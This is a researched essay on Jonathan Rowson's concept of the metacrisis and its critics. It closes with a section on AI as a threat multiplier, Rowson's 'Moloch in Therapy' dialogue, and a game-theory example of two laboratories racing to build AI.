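# Jonathan Rowson on the metacrisis and the place of AI within it

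## Who Rowson is, and three words for a world in crisis

Jonathan Rowson is a Scottish philosopher and chess grandmaster who writes about what he calls the metacrisis. Roughly, he means that climate change, failing governments, inequality and the world's other large problems have a common source in how people misread reality and misjudge what matters. He co-founded Perspectiva, a small London charity, to work on ideas of this kind. Since 2023 he has also written about artificial intelligence, usually in passing, as something that makes the other dangers worse. Rowson defines "metacrisis" largely by contrasting it with two better-known words for the condition of the world in the 2020s, "polycrisis" and "permacrisis".

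### From chess to Perspectiva

In *Tasting the Pickle*, Rowson (2021) describes growing up in Aberdeen in the last years of the Cold War. He developed type 1 diabetes at six, his father and brother developed schizophrenia while he was still a boy, and he channelled the troubles of adolescence into chess. He became a grandmaster, the highest title a player can earn, and was British champion from 2004 to 2006. *What chess can teach us about life*, Prospect's review of his memoir, notes that he was never among the two dozen or so players who make a healthy living from the game. He came to sense that "the best stories in life were elsewhere". He studied at Oxford, Harvard and Bristol and wrote a doctorate on the concept of wisdom, but by his own account never quite found an academic home.

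He spent seven years in policy research. At the RSA (the Royal Society of Arts, in London), he directed the Social Brain Centre and wrote reports on behaviour change, climate change and spirituality. The work on spirituality led to the charity. By Perspectiva's account, his report *Spiritualise* had more impact than anyone expected because influential people were ready to admit that the inner life matters to politics. In the second half of 2015 he began talking with Tomas Björkman, a Swedish entrepreneur and social theorist who had been hosting retreats on social change. Björkman had noticed that his guests argued from evidence in the formal meetings but talked about longing and purpose in small groups. Both men admired the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, but saw that its ideas for transforming the economy were not changing mainstream policy. They suspected that reformers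 left out questions of meaning for fear of looking unserious.

The charity registered in November 2016 as Perspectives on Systems, Souls and Society, a name that reflects its founders' main distinction. "Systems" refers to the outer world of processes and structures, "souls" to the inner world of thoughts and feelings, and "society" to the norms and stories that people share. In *Perspectiva in 10 Premises*, Rowson presents this as a version of a distinction that many philosophers have noticed, including Karl Popper and Jürgen Habermas. He draws the practical conclusion that nobody has to choose between changing themselves and changing the world, because each is always affecting the other.

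Perspectiva publishes books, teaches courses and helps run an annual festival at a country house in Dorset. It also holds what it calls antidebates, which mix debate with dialogue in the hope of making people humbler about what they know. Its *Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2024), which lists Rowson as chief executive, describes an antidebate in London early that year. The participants arrived without a prepared question and ended up arguing over the statement "Humanity is too weak to address the Climate Crisis."

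All this happens on a small budget. The Charity Commission's entry for *Perspectives on Systems, Souls and Society* shows income of £295,599 and spending of £415,991 for 2024. The trustees attribute the gap to a risk they took after an unexpected grant in 2022, when they expanded from two full-time staff to a team of seven. They were counting partly on online events, but audiences then tired of them.

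Perspectiva half-jokingly calls itself "an urgent one hundred year project". Perspectives on Systems, Souls and Society's *Trustees' report and financial statements* (2021) divides the work of changing the world by how long it takes. Triage, over the next one to five years, limits immediate harm. Transition, over five to twenty, adapts existing institutions to new technology and ecological conditions. Transformation, over the decades after that, redesigns the world more or less from first principles. Perspectiva puts most of its effort into transformation. On homelessness, for instance, it would ask what living conditions should look like in a civilisation that could last, with more than eight billion people in it, rather than find beds for rough sleepers or lobby a party about housing policy. It considers this work urgent because it thinks people need some picture of where they want to be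 in a century before they can tell what would be wise today.

An obvious worry is that an organisation can use a hundred-year horizon to excuse never having much to show. Some dangers also need attention sooner. Perspectiva itself lists ecological collapse and automated weapons in the wrong hands as present threats, yet still ranks triage second.

### Polycrisis and permacrisis

The word "crisis" comes from the Greek *krisis*, and in medicine it meant the point at which an illness would get better or worse. Rowson keeps that older sense. For him, a crisis calls for judgement at a moment when things could still go either way. Two words that became popular in 2022 extend this meaning in different ways.

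A polycrisis is several world systems failing at once and making one another worse. Rowson defines it more exactly in *Prefixing the World*, his September 2023 essay for Perspectiva. He defines a system as a group of connected parts that follow discernible rules within a whole, usually with some goal. People typically speak of a polycrisis when at least three such systems cannot function properly and are disrupting others that depend on them. The connections between systems then create new risks, making the whole more dangerous than the sum of the separate failures.

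His example is the Covid-19 pandemic, which made the links between health, finance and education plain to everyone. He gives it only one sentence, but the events of 2020 show how those links worked. Hospitals filled, so governments shut schools and businesses to slow the virus. Parents, including nurses, then had to stay at home with their children, and hospitals lost staff when they could least spare them. Shutting businesses reduced tax receipts just as governments were borrowing to cover people's wages, which left less money for hospitals and for the children who had missed a year of lessons. Closing schools was a sensible response to infection, but it moved part of the problem into education and finance.

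Rowson traces the idea to the French thinker Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern, whose book *Homeland Earth* appeared in English in 1999. He credits the historian Adam Tooze with the term's recent popularity. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has tried to define the term rigorously enough for policymakers to use. The *Financial Times* chose it as the word to describe 2022, and it caught on among people who attend the World Economic Forum in Davos.

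"Permacrisis" was the Collins Dictionary word of the year for 2022. It describes crisis as a lasting condition with no renewal in sight, whereas "polycrisis" describes how many things are going wrong and how they connect. Taken literally, "permacrisis" is close to a contradiction, because a crisis is a turning point and a permanent crisis never turns. Rowson argues that modern societies have run on the conviction that the future will be better, and that people who accept permanent crisis have in effect given up that conviction. He therefore takes the word to suggest that the modern age is ending. This reads a lot into the word, since most people who use it probably mean only that the bad news has not stopped.

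### "Metacrisis" before Rowson

Rowson first came across the word "metacrisis" in *The Politics of Virtue* (2016) by the theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst, where it forms part of an attack on liberalism. They use "meta-crisis" for a crisis that grows out of a system's own principles, so that the system weakens itself by succeeding, unlike an ordinary crisis, which a system can get over. They argue that too much democracy wears away the non-democratic elements that keep democracies stable, and that capital becomes so free that money loses its connection with material things. Rowan Williams, the former Archbishop of Canterbury, wrote in a review of the book that a system may stagger between crises and "never recognise the underlying mechanisms that subvert its own logic".

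Rowson draws on the American political theorist Patrick Deneen to explain how liberalism worked against its own aims. Liberal governments used the power of the state to protect the individual, which weakened the institutions between the two (for example, churches, unions and local associations). People became both more individualist and more reliant on the state. Liberals also supported free markets, which made people less free by giving companies new ways to coerce them.

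A liberal could fairly reply that competition law and freedom of association are liberal inventions too, and that monopolies and hollowed-out towns may show that governments applied liberal principles badly, rather than that the principles defeat themselves. Rowson reports Milbank and Pabst's argument without testing it against cases, but he does not need all of it. He takes from it the pattern of a way of thinking that produces its own failures without its adherents being able to see this, and he applies that pattern far beyond liberalism.

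The idea that one problem might lie behind the others is older still. Rowson points to a 1970 proposal in which the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the long-term future, listed 49 "continuous critical problems" and called them "meta-problems".

### The ten flavours

Rowson wrote "Tasting the Pickle", a long and personal essay, through the Covid lockdowns of 2020, and Perspectiva posted it in February 2021. The title combines the English phrase "in a pickle", meaning in trouble, with the sharp condiments Rowson knows from his wife's south Indian family. Tasting a pickle properly means picking out the ingredients while knowing that they make one thing. Rowson wants readers to treat the state of the world in the same way. He draws on the philosopher Owen Barfield's idea that people can distinguish between things they cannot divide, such as thinking and perceiving.

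Rowson calls the pandemic a reckoning, which made the fragility of ordinary life real to people who had known about it only in theory. He calls climate change an emergency, which requires fast action. A political and economic crisis prevents that action, because some things are going very well and others very badly, and nobody can build a case for changing several of them at once. Rowson traces people's failure to resolve that crisis to the meta-crises, which concern how they see themselves, what they know and what they can imagine. AI barely appears at this stage, though one footnote describes machine learning as a quieter emergency, in which people come to depend on systems whose workings even the engineers do not understand.

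The essay sorts the meta-crises into four patterns and then into ten "flavours". Rowson even spells the word differently for each pattern.

| Pattern | Rowson's spelling | What is missing | Flavours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-emotional | meta/crisis | A "we" that can act together | 1. Cosmopolitics |
| Educational | metacrisis | Learning on the scale the crises demand | 2. World system dynamics; 3. Historiography; 4. Philosophy of education |
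| Epistemic | meta-crisis | Awareness of how one's own thinking defeats itself | 5. Ideology; 6. Epistemology; 7. Design |
| Spiritual | meta crisis | The imagination to question what life is for | 8. Consciousness; 9. Arts and humanities; 10. Cosmovision (a picture of humanity's place in the universe) |

Milbank and Pabst supply the fifth flavour, ideology. The first, cosmopolitics, is the easiest to grasp. Campaigners say that "we" must keep coal in the ground, and the case is compelling for the inhabitants of Tuvalu, whose islands are threatened by rising seas. It looks different to an official responsible for millions of families without reliable energy in a coal-rich part of rural India. Both have good reasons, but there is no "we" that includes them both and can make a decision. Rowson sees the same problem on a smaller scale at conferences, where someone always asks what we should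 do, although everyone in the room is away from the places and networks where they could do anything.

Rowson illustrates the eighth flavour, consciousness, with Brexit. For months British politicians called one proposal after another democratic or anti-democratic, but in his view almost nobody treated the meaning of democracy as a question the public could discuss. He overstates this, since lawyers and columnists argued at length about whether a referendum could bind Parliament. Still, people seldom stepped back to examine the concept they were using in their arguments, and stepping back in this way is what he means by "going meta".

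The list is loose as a theory. Some flavours look like causes of the world's trouble, while the dissonance he describes under consciousness looks more like a symptom, and he offers no way to rank them or rule any of them out. The looseness was partly deliberate. In an interview about the essay, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 041*, he said that he gave ten kinds of meta-crisis to show how ridiculous it would be to pin the idea down to one, and that he did not think there was such a thing as "the" metacrisis.

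He had written the essay out of frustration with the word. He considered it a double negative, with an obscure prefix attached to a gloomy noun, and hopeless for talking to the general public. It also seemed false to him on a sunny day, when so much in the world was going well. He meant "the pickle" as a friendlier name for the whole predicament, which included the meta-crises.

### Why he came back to it

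When he finished, Rowson felt relieved and thought he had nothing more to say about the metacrisis. Then "polycrisis" went mainstream, and he bristled. He started a reply in January 2023, nearly published it, and kept writing until he had about 30,000 words on the idea of crisis, and possibly the start of a book. He published part of it that September as "Prefixing the World".

He cares about the prefix for a practical reason. He had seen from slogans such as "Take Back Control" and "Make America Great Again" that a phrase, repeated often enough, changes what people think they can do. In the Perspectiva essay, he argues that the same is true of the words philanthropists, academics and officials use for the state of the world, since those words shape agendas and budgets. As "polycrisis" spread among these people, he felt "a kind of avuncular responsibility" to remind them of the alternative.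 He therefore wrote a single definition of the metacrisis to put beside the rival term, although in 2021 he had called such a definition a kind of trap, and he added that it might change.

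## What Rowson means by the metacrisis

Rowson defines the metacrisis as a "historically specific threat to truth, beauty, and goodness", which people cause by persistently misunderstanding, misvaluing and misappropriating reality. He locates this threat within and between all the world's major crises. He calls it a root cause that is both singular and plural, and a many-sided delusion that arises from the exhaustion of modernity and does harm through institutions and culture.

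### The definition, clause by clause

Philosophers have traditionally treated truth, beauty and goodness as worth having for their own sake. Rowson begins with them, rather than with deaths or degrees of warming, because he thinks people are losing the ability to see that anything has value in itself. In the Perspectiva essay he blames this partly on markets, where everything is a means to something else. The threat is "historically specific" because Rowson is concerned with the mistakes people make about the world in modernity, the era of faith in science, reason and progress, at a time when that faith is running out.

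Rowson does not explain how the three kinds of mistake differ, but a forest can illustrate the differences. A company that sees a forest only as a stock of timber has misunderstood it, because the forest also holds soil and water in place. If the company counts only the price of the timber, it has misvalued the forest, and if it fells trees that other people depend on, it has misappropriated the forest. Misappropriating is an act, so the definition covers what people do as well as what they think.

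Rowson describes the metacrisis as "singular and plural". On Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification (2024), he said that it is one thing, "our view of the world", which shows up separately in the economy, in war and in human relations.

The exhaustion of modernity is both material and spiritual. An economy built on growth is running into the limits of the planet, and people are ceasing to believe the story of progress that made the effort seem worthwhile. Rowson calls the delusion a root cause, yet he says it arises from modernity's exhaustion, which seems to be an earlier cause. Later in the essay he lists endless growth on a finite planet among the delusions, so the delusion also helps to exhaust modernity. He probably has a loop in mind, which could explain a lot but would have no root cause.

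Rowson uses "metacrisis" to mean something that would still be there if someone dealt with climate collapse, inequality, AI and the other crises one at a time. People who hear the word for the first time usually take it to mean the sum of those crises. In a film described in Emerge's *Jonathan Rowson, Katie Teague & Metacrisis Videos* (2023), Rowson offers "all-the-crises-put-together" as the quick definition, but remarks that people who then say "Oh, I see!" don't. The sum leaves out how people look at the crises, which he thinks is part of what is wrong.

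### Within, between and beyond

The prefix "meta" has several meanings in Greek, and Rowson uses most of them. The simplest is "after", as in Aristotle's metaphysics, which got its name because it came after his physics. In "metacrisis", Rowson relies mainly on three others.

Rowson uses "within" to draw attention to interiority, the inner side of human life. He thinks that any policy rests on a story about what a human being is and what life is for, and that the current story does not equip people for a danger on this scale. He borrows an illustration from the novelist Robert Pirsig, who wrote that if people tear down a factory but keep the way of thinking that produced it, they will build another.

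"Between" refers to relationships, including the one between people and the world they are trying to understand. It also suggests that two crises can be linked by a habit of mind that contributes to both, even where neither causes the other. Rowson looks for this kind of link, while someone studying a polycrisis looks for ways one failure causes another, as when closed schools keep nurses at home.

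"Beyond" refers to a different worldview and to a life less dominated by the idea of crisis. Taken literally, "metacrisis" means "after crisis", which is why Rowson says in his subtitle that it "is not really a crisis at all". He suspects that people who are always in crisis look only for things they can fix and miss slower possibilities.

Rowson also says that "meta" is more a move people make in conversation than a word with a meaning. In his 2021 essay, he gives the example of going meta on apples and oranges, which leads to fruit, then food, then agriculture, and eventually land and climate. Going meta can also be a way of avoiding things. Someone who announces that "this conversation is going nowhere" has gone meta and ended any shared inquiry. Rowson warns that talk of the metacrisis can become this kind of escape, from lived experience into abstraction.

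### What lies behind the shopping

Rowson gives his examples in a single parenthesis: the emotional needs that drive consumerism, the denial of death at the root of climate inertia, and scapegoating as a threat to democracy. He does not explain how these mechanisms work.

Consumerism might work like this. A man who feels that he does not amount to much buys a large car, because on his street it shows that its owner has done well. The feeling lifts for a few months and then returns, partly because the neighbours have bought cars too. Carmakers learn to advertise to the feeling, and the government counts the sales as growth and comes to rely on the tax. In Perspectiva's terms, systems (the factory and the tax receipts), souls (the man's unease) and society (the meaning of a large car) help to sustain one another.

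A government that attends only to systems might raise the tax on petrol. The man would drive less, but he would still feel small. He might spend the money he saved on flights, or vote for a party that promised to abolish the tax. This is what Rowson means when he says that systems are full of emotions and that most talk of changing them is bogus. But the example supports a more modest conclusion, that the policy would be incomplete rather than useless, since it would still reduce the man's driving.

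The denial of death is harder to follow. Presumably the idea is that people avoid thinking about their own death, so they look away from warnings of ecological catastrophe that remind them of it. Some people probably do. But much climate inertia exists because the costs of cutting emissions fall on particular voters now, while most of the benefits go to other people later. That would still be a problem if everyone accepted their own mortality.

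### The case against "polycrisis"

Rowson explains his objection to the word "polycrisis" through five yes-or-no questions, which he admits are leading. He expects people who answer no to all five to side with advocates of the polycrisis, and people who answer yes to all five, as he does, to prefer "metacrisis". In June 2024 Thomas Homer-Dixon and Megan Shipman discussed the essay in *Mind over matter?* and gave the answers of the polycrisis team at the Cascade Institute, the Canadian centre that has tried to make "polycrisis" a rigorous concept. Homer-Dixon is the institute's executive director and Shipman its polycrisis fellow.

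| Rowson's question, shortened | What he thinks polycrisis theorists believe | The Cascade team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the world's problems have an underlying cause that people might do something about? | No such cause is discernible | No, and looking for a single cause is reductionist |
| 2. Do the usual tools of the powerful (policy, regulation, trade, technology, growth) tend to make the problems worse? | They do not consider that these approaches might be deluded | Yes |
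| 3. Does this moment in history call for a fundamental shift in people's relationship to reality? | They compare historical data without questioning their own worldview | Yes |
| 4. Should people choose their words for the global situation with great care? | "Polycrisis" is good enough | Yes |
| 5. Does the very idea of crisis get in the way of change? | A crisis mentality usefully focuses attention | Perhaps, but not necessarily |

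Homer-Dixon called the quiz an exercise in building straw men, and these answers support his criticism. Even Andrew Curry, a London futures researcher and a sympathetic reader, called it "slightly loaded" in *The problem with ‘polycrisis’* (Resilience, 2023). But the quiz does identify one real disagreement, over whether the world's problems have a common cause.

Rowson also objects to the effect "polycrisis" has on people who use it. In the essay he says the word leaves them as despairing spectators, waiting for instructions, who see a vast machine malfunctioning "out there" and cannot find themselves anywhere in it. Talking to Hagens, he made nearly the opposite complaint, that the word reassures leaders, who can treat the polycrisis like their other problems and carry on as technocrats. Both could be true, since the word might comfort an official with a budget and paralyse a citizen without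 one, but Rowson gives no evidence for either effect.

Rowson's more philosophical objection is that "polycrisis is strong on systems, but light on society, and mute on souls". He thinks systems, society and souls are three kinds of reality that people come to know in different ways. An economist can measure a fall in output from outside, but no one can learn that way what it is like to live in a town that has lost its purpose. A theory limited to what outsiders can measure will therefore treat people as fixed, even though their feelings and values may be what most needs to change.

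This is a fair criticism of some work on the polycrisis, but the word itself doesn't require the omission. In *The social pathology of polycrisis*, Stephen Purdey (2025) uses it while arguing that the root causes are both material and "ideational". *Metacrisis*, The Wider Angle's survey of metacrisis theories, notes that if a metacrisis is a set of interacting crises that includes psychological and cultural ones, it fits the usual definition of a polycrisis. Rowson therefore needs the claim about a common root to distinguish the two ideas.

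### Delusion and the divided brain

Rowson sees delusion as the common root. He takes the word from psychiatry and applies it to whole societies, whose habits and institutions can embody a misreading of reality even when their members are sane. His examples include endless growth and going to war without good reason. He calls the word a signpost because it points towards the different ways people misread things without describing them exactly.

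Rowson draws on religion to explain the deeper sources of the metacrisis. He cites the Christian idea of sin, the Hindu idea of *maya* (roughly, illusion) and a Buddhist account of lack, the feeling that something is missing from oneself. These ideas differ more than he allows, since someone under an illusion cannot see what is there, whereas a sinner may see it clearly and do wrong anyway. All three also describe people in every age, so they cannot explain why the threat should be specific to this one.

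The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, whose work Rowson has promoted for more than a decade, offers a possible explanation. The RSA's 2013 report *Divided Brain, Divided World* contains a long dialogue between them, and Perspectiva published McGilchrist's two-volume *The Matter with Things* in 2021.

Prospect's *Iain McGilchrist and the battle over the left-brain, right-brain theory* (2022) explains McGilchrist's thesis through two needs that every animal has. Catching food takes narrow attention to a target, and avoiding being eaten takes broad attention to whatever might turn up. McGilchrist argues that the left hemisphere specialises in narrow attention and the right in broad attention. Both take part in almost everything, but the left breaks things into parts it can use, while the right sees them whole and in context. He thinks the right should be in charge, but argues that over the last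 200 years or so Western societies have come to understand the world in the left hemisphere's way and then rebuilt it to match. Rowson takes this to be "delusion writ large".

Many neuroscientists do not accept McGilchrist's thesis. He gave the 2026 Boyle Lecture, part of a London series on science and religion, and Michael Spezio, a neuroscientist at Scripps College, responded with a long complaint. McGilchrist associates understanding metaphor with the right hemisphere, but Spezio's *The Boyle Lectures and the Brain* cites two studies that link it to the left. In a 2018 study of patients with brain damage, everyone who had specifically lost the ability to understand metaphors had damage on the left. A 2023 analysis that pooled 30 brain-scanning studies with 480 participants found that metaphor activated five regions, all on the left.

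Fraser Watts, replying to Spezio, accepted his summary of the scans but doubted that they settle the matter, because a scan shows where a task takes place, while McGilchrist's theory is about how each hemisphere approaches it. Watts thought studies of brain damage mostly support McGilchrist. He also suggested that people could keep the two modes of thinking as a psychological theory and drop the claim about where in the brain they occur.

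Rowson could accept that suggestion without losing much. In 2021 he said that the problem "cannot be reduced to the brain". McGilchrist does not offer the hemispheres as a complete cause of history either. In *A response to commentators* (2019), he said that his account complements economic, political and other explanations. He did not claim to explain the rise of Calvinism, for example, only to recognise in it a way of being in the world that he had seen elsewhere. That is a reasonable position, but recognising a pattern is a much weaker claim than identifying a root cause.

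### Is it just capitalism?

Many people on the left would say that capitalism is the common root of the world's crises. Rowson says this is "probably correct", and then asks what capitalism is, if not a dysfunctional relationship between systems, souls and society. He admits he is partly joking, but his serious point is that political economy is only one dimension of the problem, and that greed and delusion arguably drive capitalism.

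Rowson says he is impressed by Jason Moore, a historian who argues that capitalism "organises nature", but Moore would probably not be impressed by Rowson. In *Nature and Other Dangerous Words*, Moore (2024) calls capitalism the culprit in the climate crisis and complains that intellectuals have taught people to blame its fantasy of self-regulating markets instead of class exploitation. Rowson's talk of delusion seems open to the same complaint. The owner of a coal mine may understand climate science and also know how much money there is in coal, in which case he is not deluded, at least about his own interests. Rowson can say that the owner misvalues the world, and many people would agree, but this moral judgement does not explain why the owner has the power to act on his preferences when the villagers downstream do not.

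Rowson takes power into account. In his premises for the charity, he insists that any credible path has to reckon with self-interest, conflict and corruption. He also says the core problem in responding to ecological collapse is that no shared power exists to coordinate a response, which sounds more like political science than a theory of delusion. But he is reluctant to put all the blame on the powerful. He told Hagens about an exercise he arranged at the RSA with a climate campaigner who felt uneasy about attacking fossil fuel companies when her own life depended on their products. Participants stood around the room to represent the parties, and a facilitator asked the man representing the industry to say "I am evil". He said it, but reported that it felt like nonsense. Then he said "I am the past", which felt about right. The campaigner found this cathartic. Rowson adds that responsibility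 is unequal and that some people in the industry may be evil too, but Moore could reply that the industry is not just the past, because it still employs lobbyists.

### Ideas all the way down

Homer-Dixon thinks the essay contains a credible argument and is receptive to its emphasis on ideas. But he reads Rowson as suggesting that "it's ultimately ideas all the way down", so that repairing human consciousness would eventually repair everything built on it. He also finds Rowson insensitive to the physical side of the predicament. Modern societies depend on fossil fuels because these fuels hold so much energy in so little space, and a change in how people think would not remove the need to heat hospitals and make fertiliser.

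Rowson had criticised "polycrisis" for being merely descriptive. Shipman replies that people need description at this stage, because naming a thing leads to studying it, and understanding has to come before action. She agrees that some worldviews must change, but thinks that "metacrisis", by locating crises inside people, overstates how much power they have there. The word may also suggest that the crises are imaginary, or remind people of Mark Zuckerberg's company. Homer-Dixon thinks the denial of death is close to the central issue, while Shipman asks what it means.

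Rowson had already answered part of this in the essay, where he says that people should not set down their political, economic and technological tools. He thinks a new government or economy is worth having but will not take root unless people also change how they understand themselves and what life is for, mainly through a broad kind of education he calls Bildung. He says that political problems arise in a culture with spiritual dimensions, and that people will keep floundering if they neglect those dimensions. But he denies that these problems have spiritual roots and therefore spiritual solutions.

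That answers Homer-Dixon, but it leaves Rowson claiming only that inner change is necessary and that reformers neglect it, which Purdey and probably most of the Cascade team could accept. Elsewhere in the same essay, Rowson makes the stronger claim that delusion is the underlying cause of the world's problems. That is far harder to defend, but without it he has no reason to insist on the word "metacrisis".

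Other theorists of the metacrisis raise the material objection in a different form. The best known, Daniel Schmachtenberger, emphasises traps in which each party acts sensibly but the combined result is one nobody wanted. No country wants climate change, but one that cuts emissions alone pays the full cost and gets only a small share of the benefit. The Wider Angle reads Schmachtenberger as doubting that education in wisdom can work at scale against such incentives, and Rowson as seeing inner work as a way out of the traps. Rowson can point to Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that manage shared resources successfully, but it is unclear whether the trust and restraint that work in such communities could bind nearly 200 governments.

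Curry defends the essay on separate grounds. Rowson persuaded him that, of the two words, "metacrisis" gives people a stronger sense that they can act. He compares the difference to a change in his own field. From the 1970s to the 1990s, much business forecasting treated the future as something "out there" and paid little attention to values, power or ethics. More recent work also considers the forecasters themselves. If Curry is right, the word could be useful even if the crises have no common root. His claim would be fairly easy to test by giving similar groups the same facts under different names and seeing what they did next.

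### What evidence would show a common root

To test the stronger claim, researchers would need to look for something that Rowson's view predicts and the polycrisis view does not. Finding that crises are tangled together would not help, since crises that feed one another look tangled with or without a common source. Crises that barely affect one another would be more informative. If the same habit of mind lay behind overfishing in one country and the neglect of old people in another, with little trade or policy connecting them, that would support Rowson's view.

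Comparisons between societies could also help. Among countries with similar wealth and energy supplies, those whose people care less about status and possessions should do better on several crises at once. The Soviet Union offers a rough historical comparison. It had abolished private capital, but its planners drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. This counts against blaming capitalism alone and fits Rowson's idea that modern societies habitually treat nature as raw material. It fits Schmachtenberger's emphasis on rivalry equally well, since the Soviet Union was racing to catch up with the West.

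Any such test needs a way of detecting delusion other than by the damage it supposedly does. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the ruin of a forest would count as proof that people had misread it. McGilchrist's theory of the brain's hemispheres might have supplied an independent sign of delusion, so the dispute about it matters more to Rowson's argument than he acknowledges. The phrase "singular and plural" makes testing harder, because if researchers found ten unrelated misreadings behind ten crises, he could call them facets of one delusion. He has also argued that people now disagree so deeply about what is real that no neutral ground remains for settling the question. The Wider Angle points out that this scepticism undermines other theories of the metacrisis, and it seems to undermine his own too.

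The ozone layer is a hard case for Rowson. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Companies found substitutes and the layer began to recover, without any noticeable change in how people understood the self or the meaning of life. Rowson could reply that the substitutes were affordable and that societies never depended on aerosol propellant as they do on oil. That is a good reply, but it explains the difference between ozone and climate by the cost and usefulness of physical materials, which Homer-Dixon accused him of overlooking.

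## Where AI fits in Rowson's account

AI does not appear in Rowson's definition of the metacrisis, and for years he said little about it. "Tasting the Pickle" mentions it in a footnote. His 2023 essay for Perspectiva contains two short remarks about it, which suggest different views. In the same year he wrote a comic dialogue in which a demon tries to talk about AI but never gets to. He set out a fuller position only in 2026.

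### Two remarks from 2023

Rowson's first remark about AI comes in a very long sentence listing pressures on the modern world, including addictive smartphones, gene editing, deep fakes and the lack of a competent political class. He places AI between virtual reality and climate collapse, and calls it "a kind of enigmatic and accelerating threat multiplier". A threat multiplier makes other dangers worse, in addition to any danger it poses itself. Military planners popularised the term to describe climate change, because a drought seldom starts a war on its own but can push a hungry and badly governed country into one.

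Rowson does not say how AI multiplies threats. He may have in mind cases like a forged video of a minister, which does more harm in a country where people already distrust the news. On this reading, AI accelerates troubles that would exist without it.

The second remark comes much later, where Rowson discusses John Milbank's idea that the foundations of modern life contain hidden tensions. He thinks people can feel these tensions in "the optimising logic of unthinking machines", among other places. He fears that this logic, together with that of markets, could leave people unable to see that anything has value in itself. He gives no example, but a video service could be one. Its engineers cannot measure whether someone spent an evening well, so they have the software maximise the minutes people watch. Viewers then get more of whatever keeps them watching, whether or not it is a good use of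 their evening.

This gives AI a larger part. If the metacrisis is a habit of misreading and misvaluing reality, then a technology that turns everything into a quantity to maximise looks like the same habit built into a machine. AI would be an expression of the metacrisis, and a threat to meaning as well as to safety. But this is an inference, because Rowson only lists "unthinking machines" among the places where the tensions show, and he may have meant little more than the algorithms that choose what people see on their phones. The word "unthinking" has also dated, since by 2026 he was worrying about AI systems that are good at getting around obstacles.

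### Moloch goes to therapy

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg used him in his 1950s poem *Howl*, and the blogger Scott Alexander later used him to represent competition that leads to an outcome nobody wants. In "Moloch in Therapy" (2023), Rowson sends him to a therapist. The writer Sarah Wilson ran an edited version in her newsletter as *If moloch were to go to therapy*.

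Moloch comes to therapy to discuss his role in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. He describes himself as the logic that led the old lady who swallowed a fly to swallow a spider to catch it, and eventually to eat a horse. People used to bring him children, but now they bring him smartphones, GDP figures and tall buildings. He complains that some people expect him to take over the infrastructure of AI. The therapist asks about his parents, and Moloch turns out to have no mother, to crave power and to need love. The session ends without a discussion of AI.

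In a comment below the newsletter, Rowson wrote that people treat Moloch as part of "the system" and forget that systems have psyches too. He added that anyone who imagines Moloch in therapy is also imagining humanity there. Although Rowson does not say so, a reader could take the dialogue to mean that people who argue about aligning AI have started in the wrong place, because they have not asked what drives them to build it.

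Rowson said he was intrigued by Moloch, a demon whose design leads him to harm people without necessarily wanting to. God made Moloch as an opponent, so Moloch can want what God wants but cannot want to want it. Researchers worry that AI systems could similarly do harm without malice, because of how their makers trained them. Rowson may or may not have intended the parallel. It does not extend to the treatment, which addresses Moloch's separation from his mother, a problem nobody attributes to a badly trained model.

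### A race between two laboratories

In this invented example of the kind of competition that Moloch stands for, two laboratories are each deciding whether to pause work on a dangerous AI system or race to finish it. The numbers measure how much each laboratory values each outcome.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

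If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too but 4 by racing, because it wins the whole market. If B races, A gets nothing by pausing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused. Promising to pause does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise. Even someone who cared only about safety might race for fear that the other laboratory would be more careless.

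Moloch says he hates game theory, the branch of economics that studies such situations. He thinks it leads people to mistake their own assumptions for facts of nature, and then to blame him for the result. He says they use him as a scapegoat to excuse their own inertia, when the real trouble is that they won't build institutions equal to the problems they have created. Moloch is a demon defending himself, so Rowson may not agree with everything he says, but the complaint resembles Rowson's objection that "polycrisis" turns people into spectators.

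The payoffs partly support Rowson's Moloch explanation. Suppose a regulator can detect racing and fine it 2 points. A laboratory that races alone now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by pausing. If both race, each gets −1, and either would do better to pause and get 0. Pausing is now the better choice in both cases, even though neither laboratory has become wiser. The Montreal agreement on ozone is hard to reconcile with Rowson's theory of delusion, but it supports his Moloch explanation. Its members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive.

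But someone has to create the regulator. No existing regulator has the power to stop the race in both the United States and China. The governments that might create one are in much the same position as the laboratories, since each would like the others to accept limits first. Moloch's defence does not address this difficulty. People in general may be able to build the institution even if no single government can do it alone. Rowson described this problem in 2021, when he wrote about the missing "we" that could decide whether to leave coal in the ground.

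### Rivalry multiplied by technology

Daniel Schmachtenberger puts such races at the centre of the metacrisis. According to Rowson's Perspectiva essay, Schmachtenberger wants people to see problems as fully as possible, so that solving one doesn't cause harm elsewhere. He also wants them to look for "generator functions", the underlying processes that keep producing catastrophic risks. The three Rowson names are rivalry, exponential technology, and people's consumption of the natural systems they depend on.

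In *What is Worldmaking?* (2026), Rowson recalls Schmachtenberger's formula as something like "rivalrous dynamics, multiplied by exponential technology, self-terminates", though he could not find the exact wording. The reasoning is that rivals have always fought, but weak tools limited the damage they could do. Competition pushes each side to improve its tools, so the potential damage keeps growing while the planet stays the same size. Eventually one round of the contest does enough damage to end it. AI fits this account because rivals want it for itself and can also use it to develop other technologies faster.

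A talk in Berlin had reminded Rowson of the formula. In October 2026, 180 people met there for the Worldmaking Forum, which Erik Fernholm opened with his own equation, "Moloch+AI = Death". Rowson calls the two statements equivalent, but they differ as arithmetic. If rivalry, or Moloch, falls to zero, the danger disappears from Schmachtenberger's product, however powerful the technology, while AI remains in Fernholm's sum. Fernholm probably did not choose the plus sign with care, but the difference matches a disagreement among people who worry about AI over whether it is dangerous only because rivals are building it or would be dangerous anyway.

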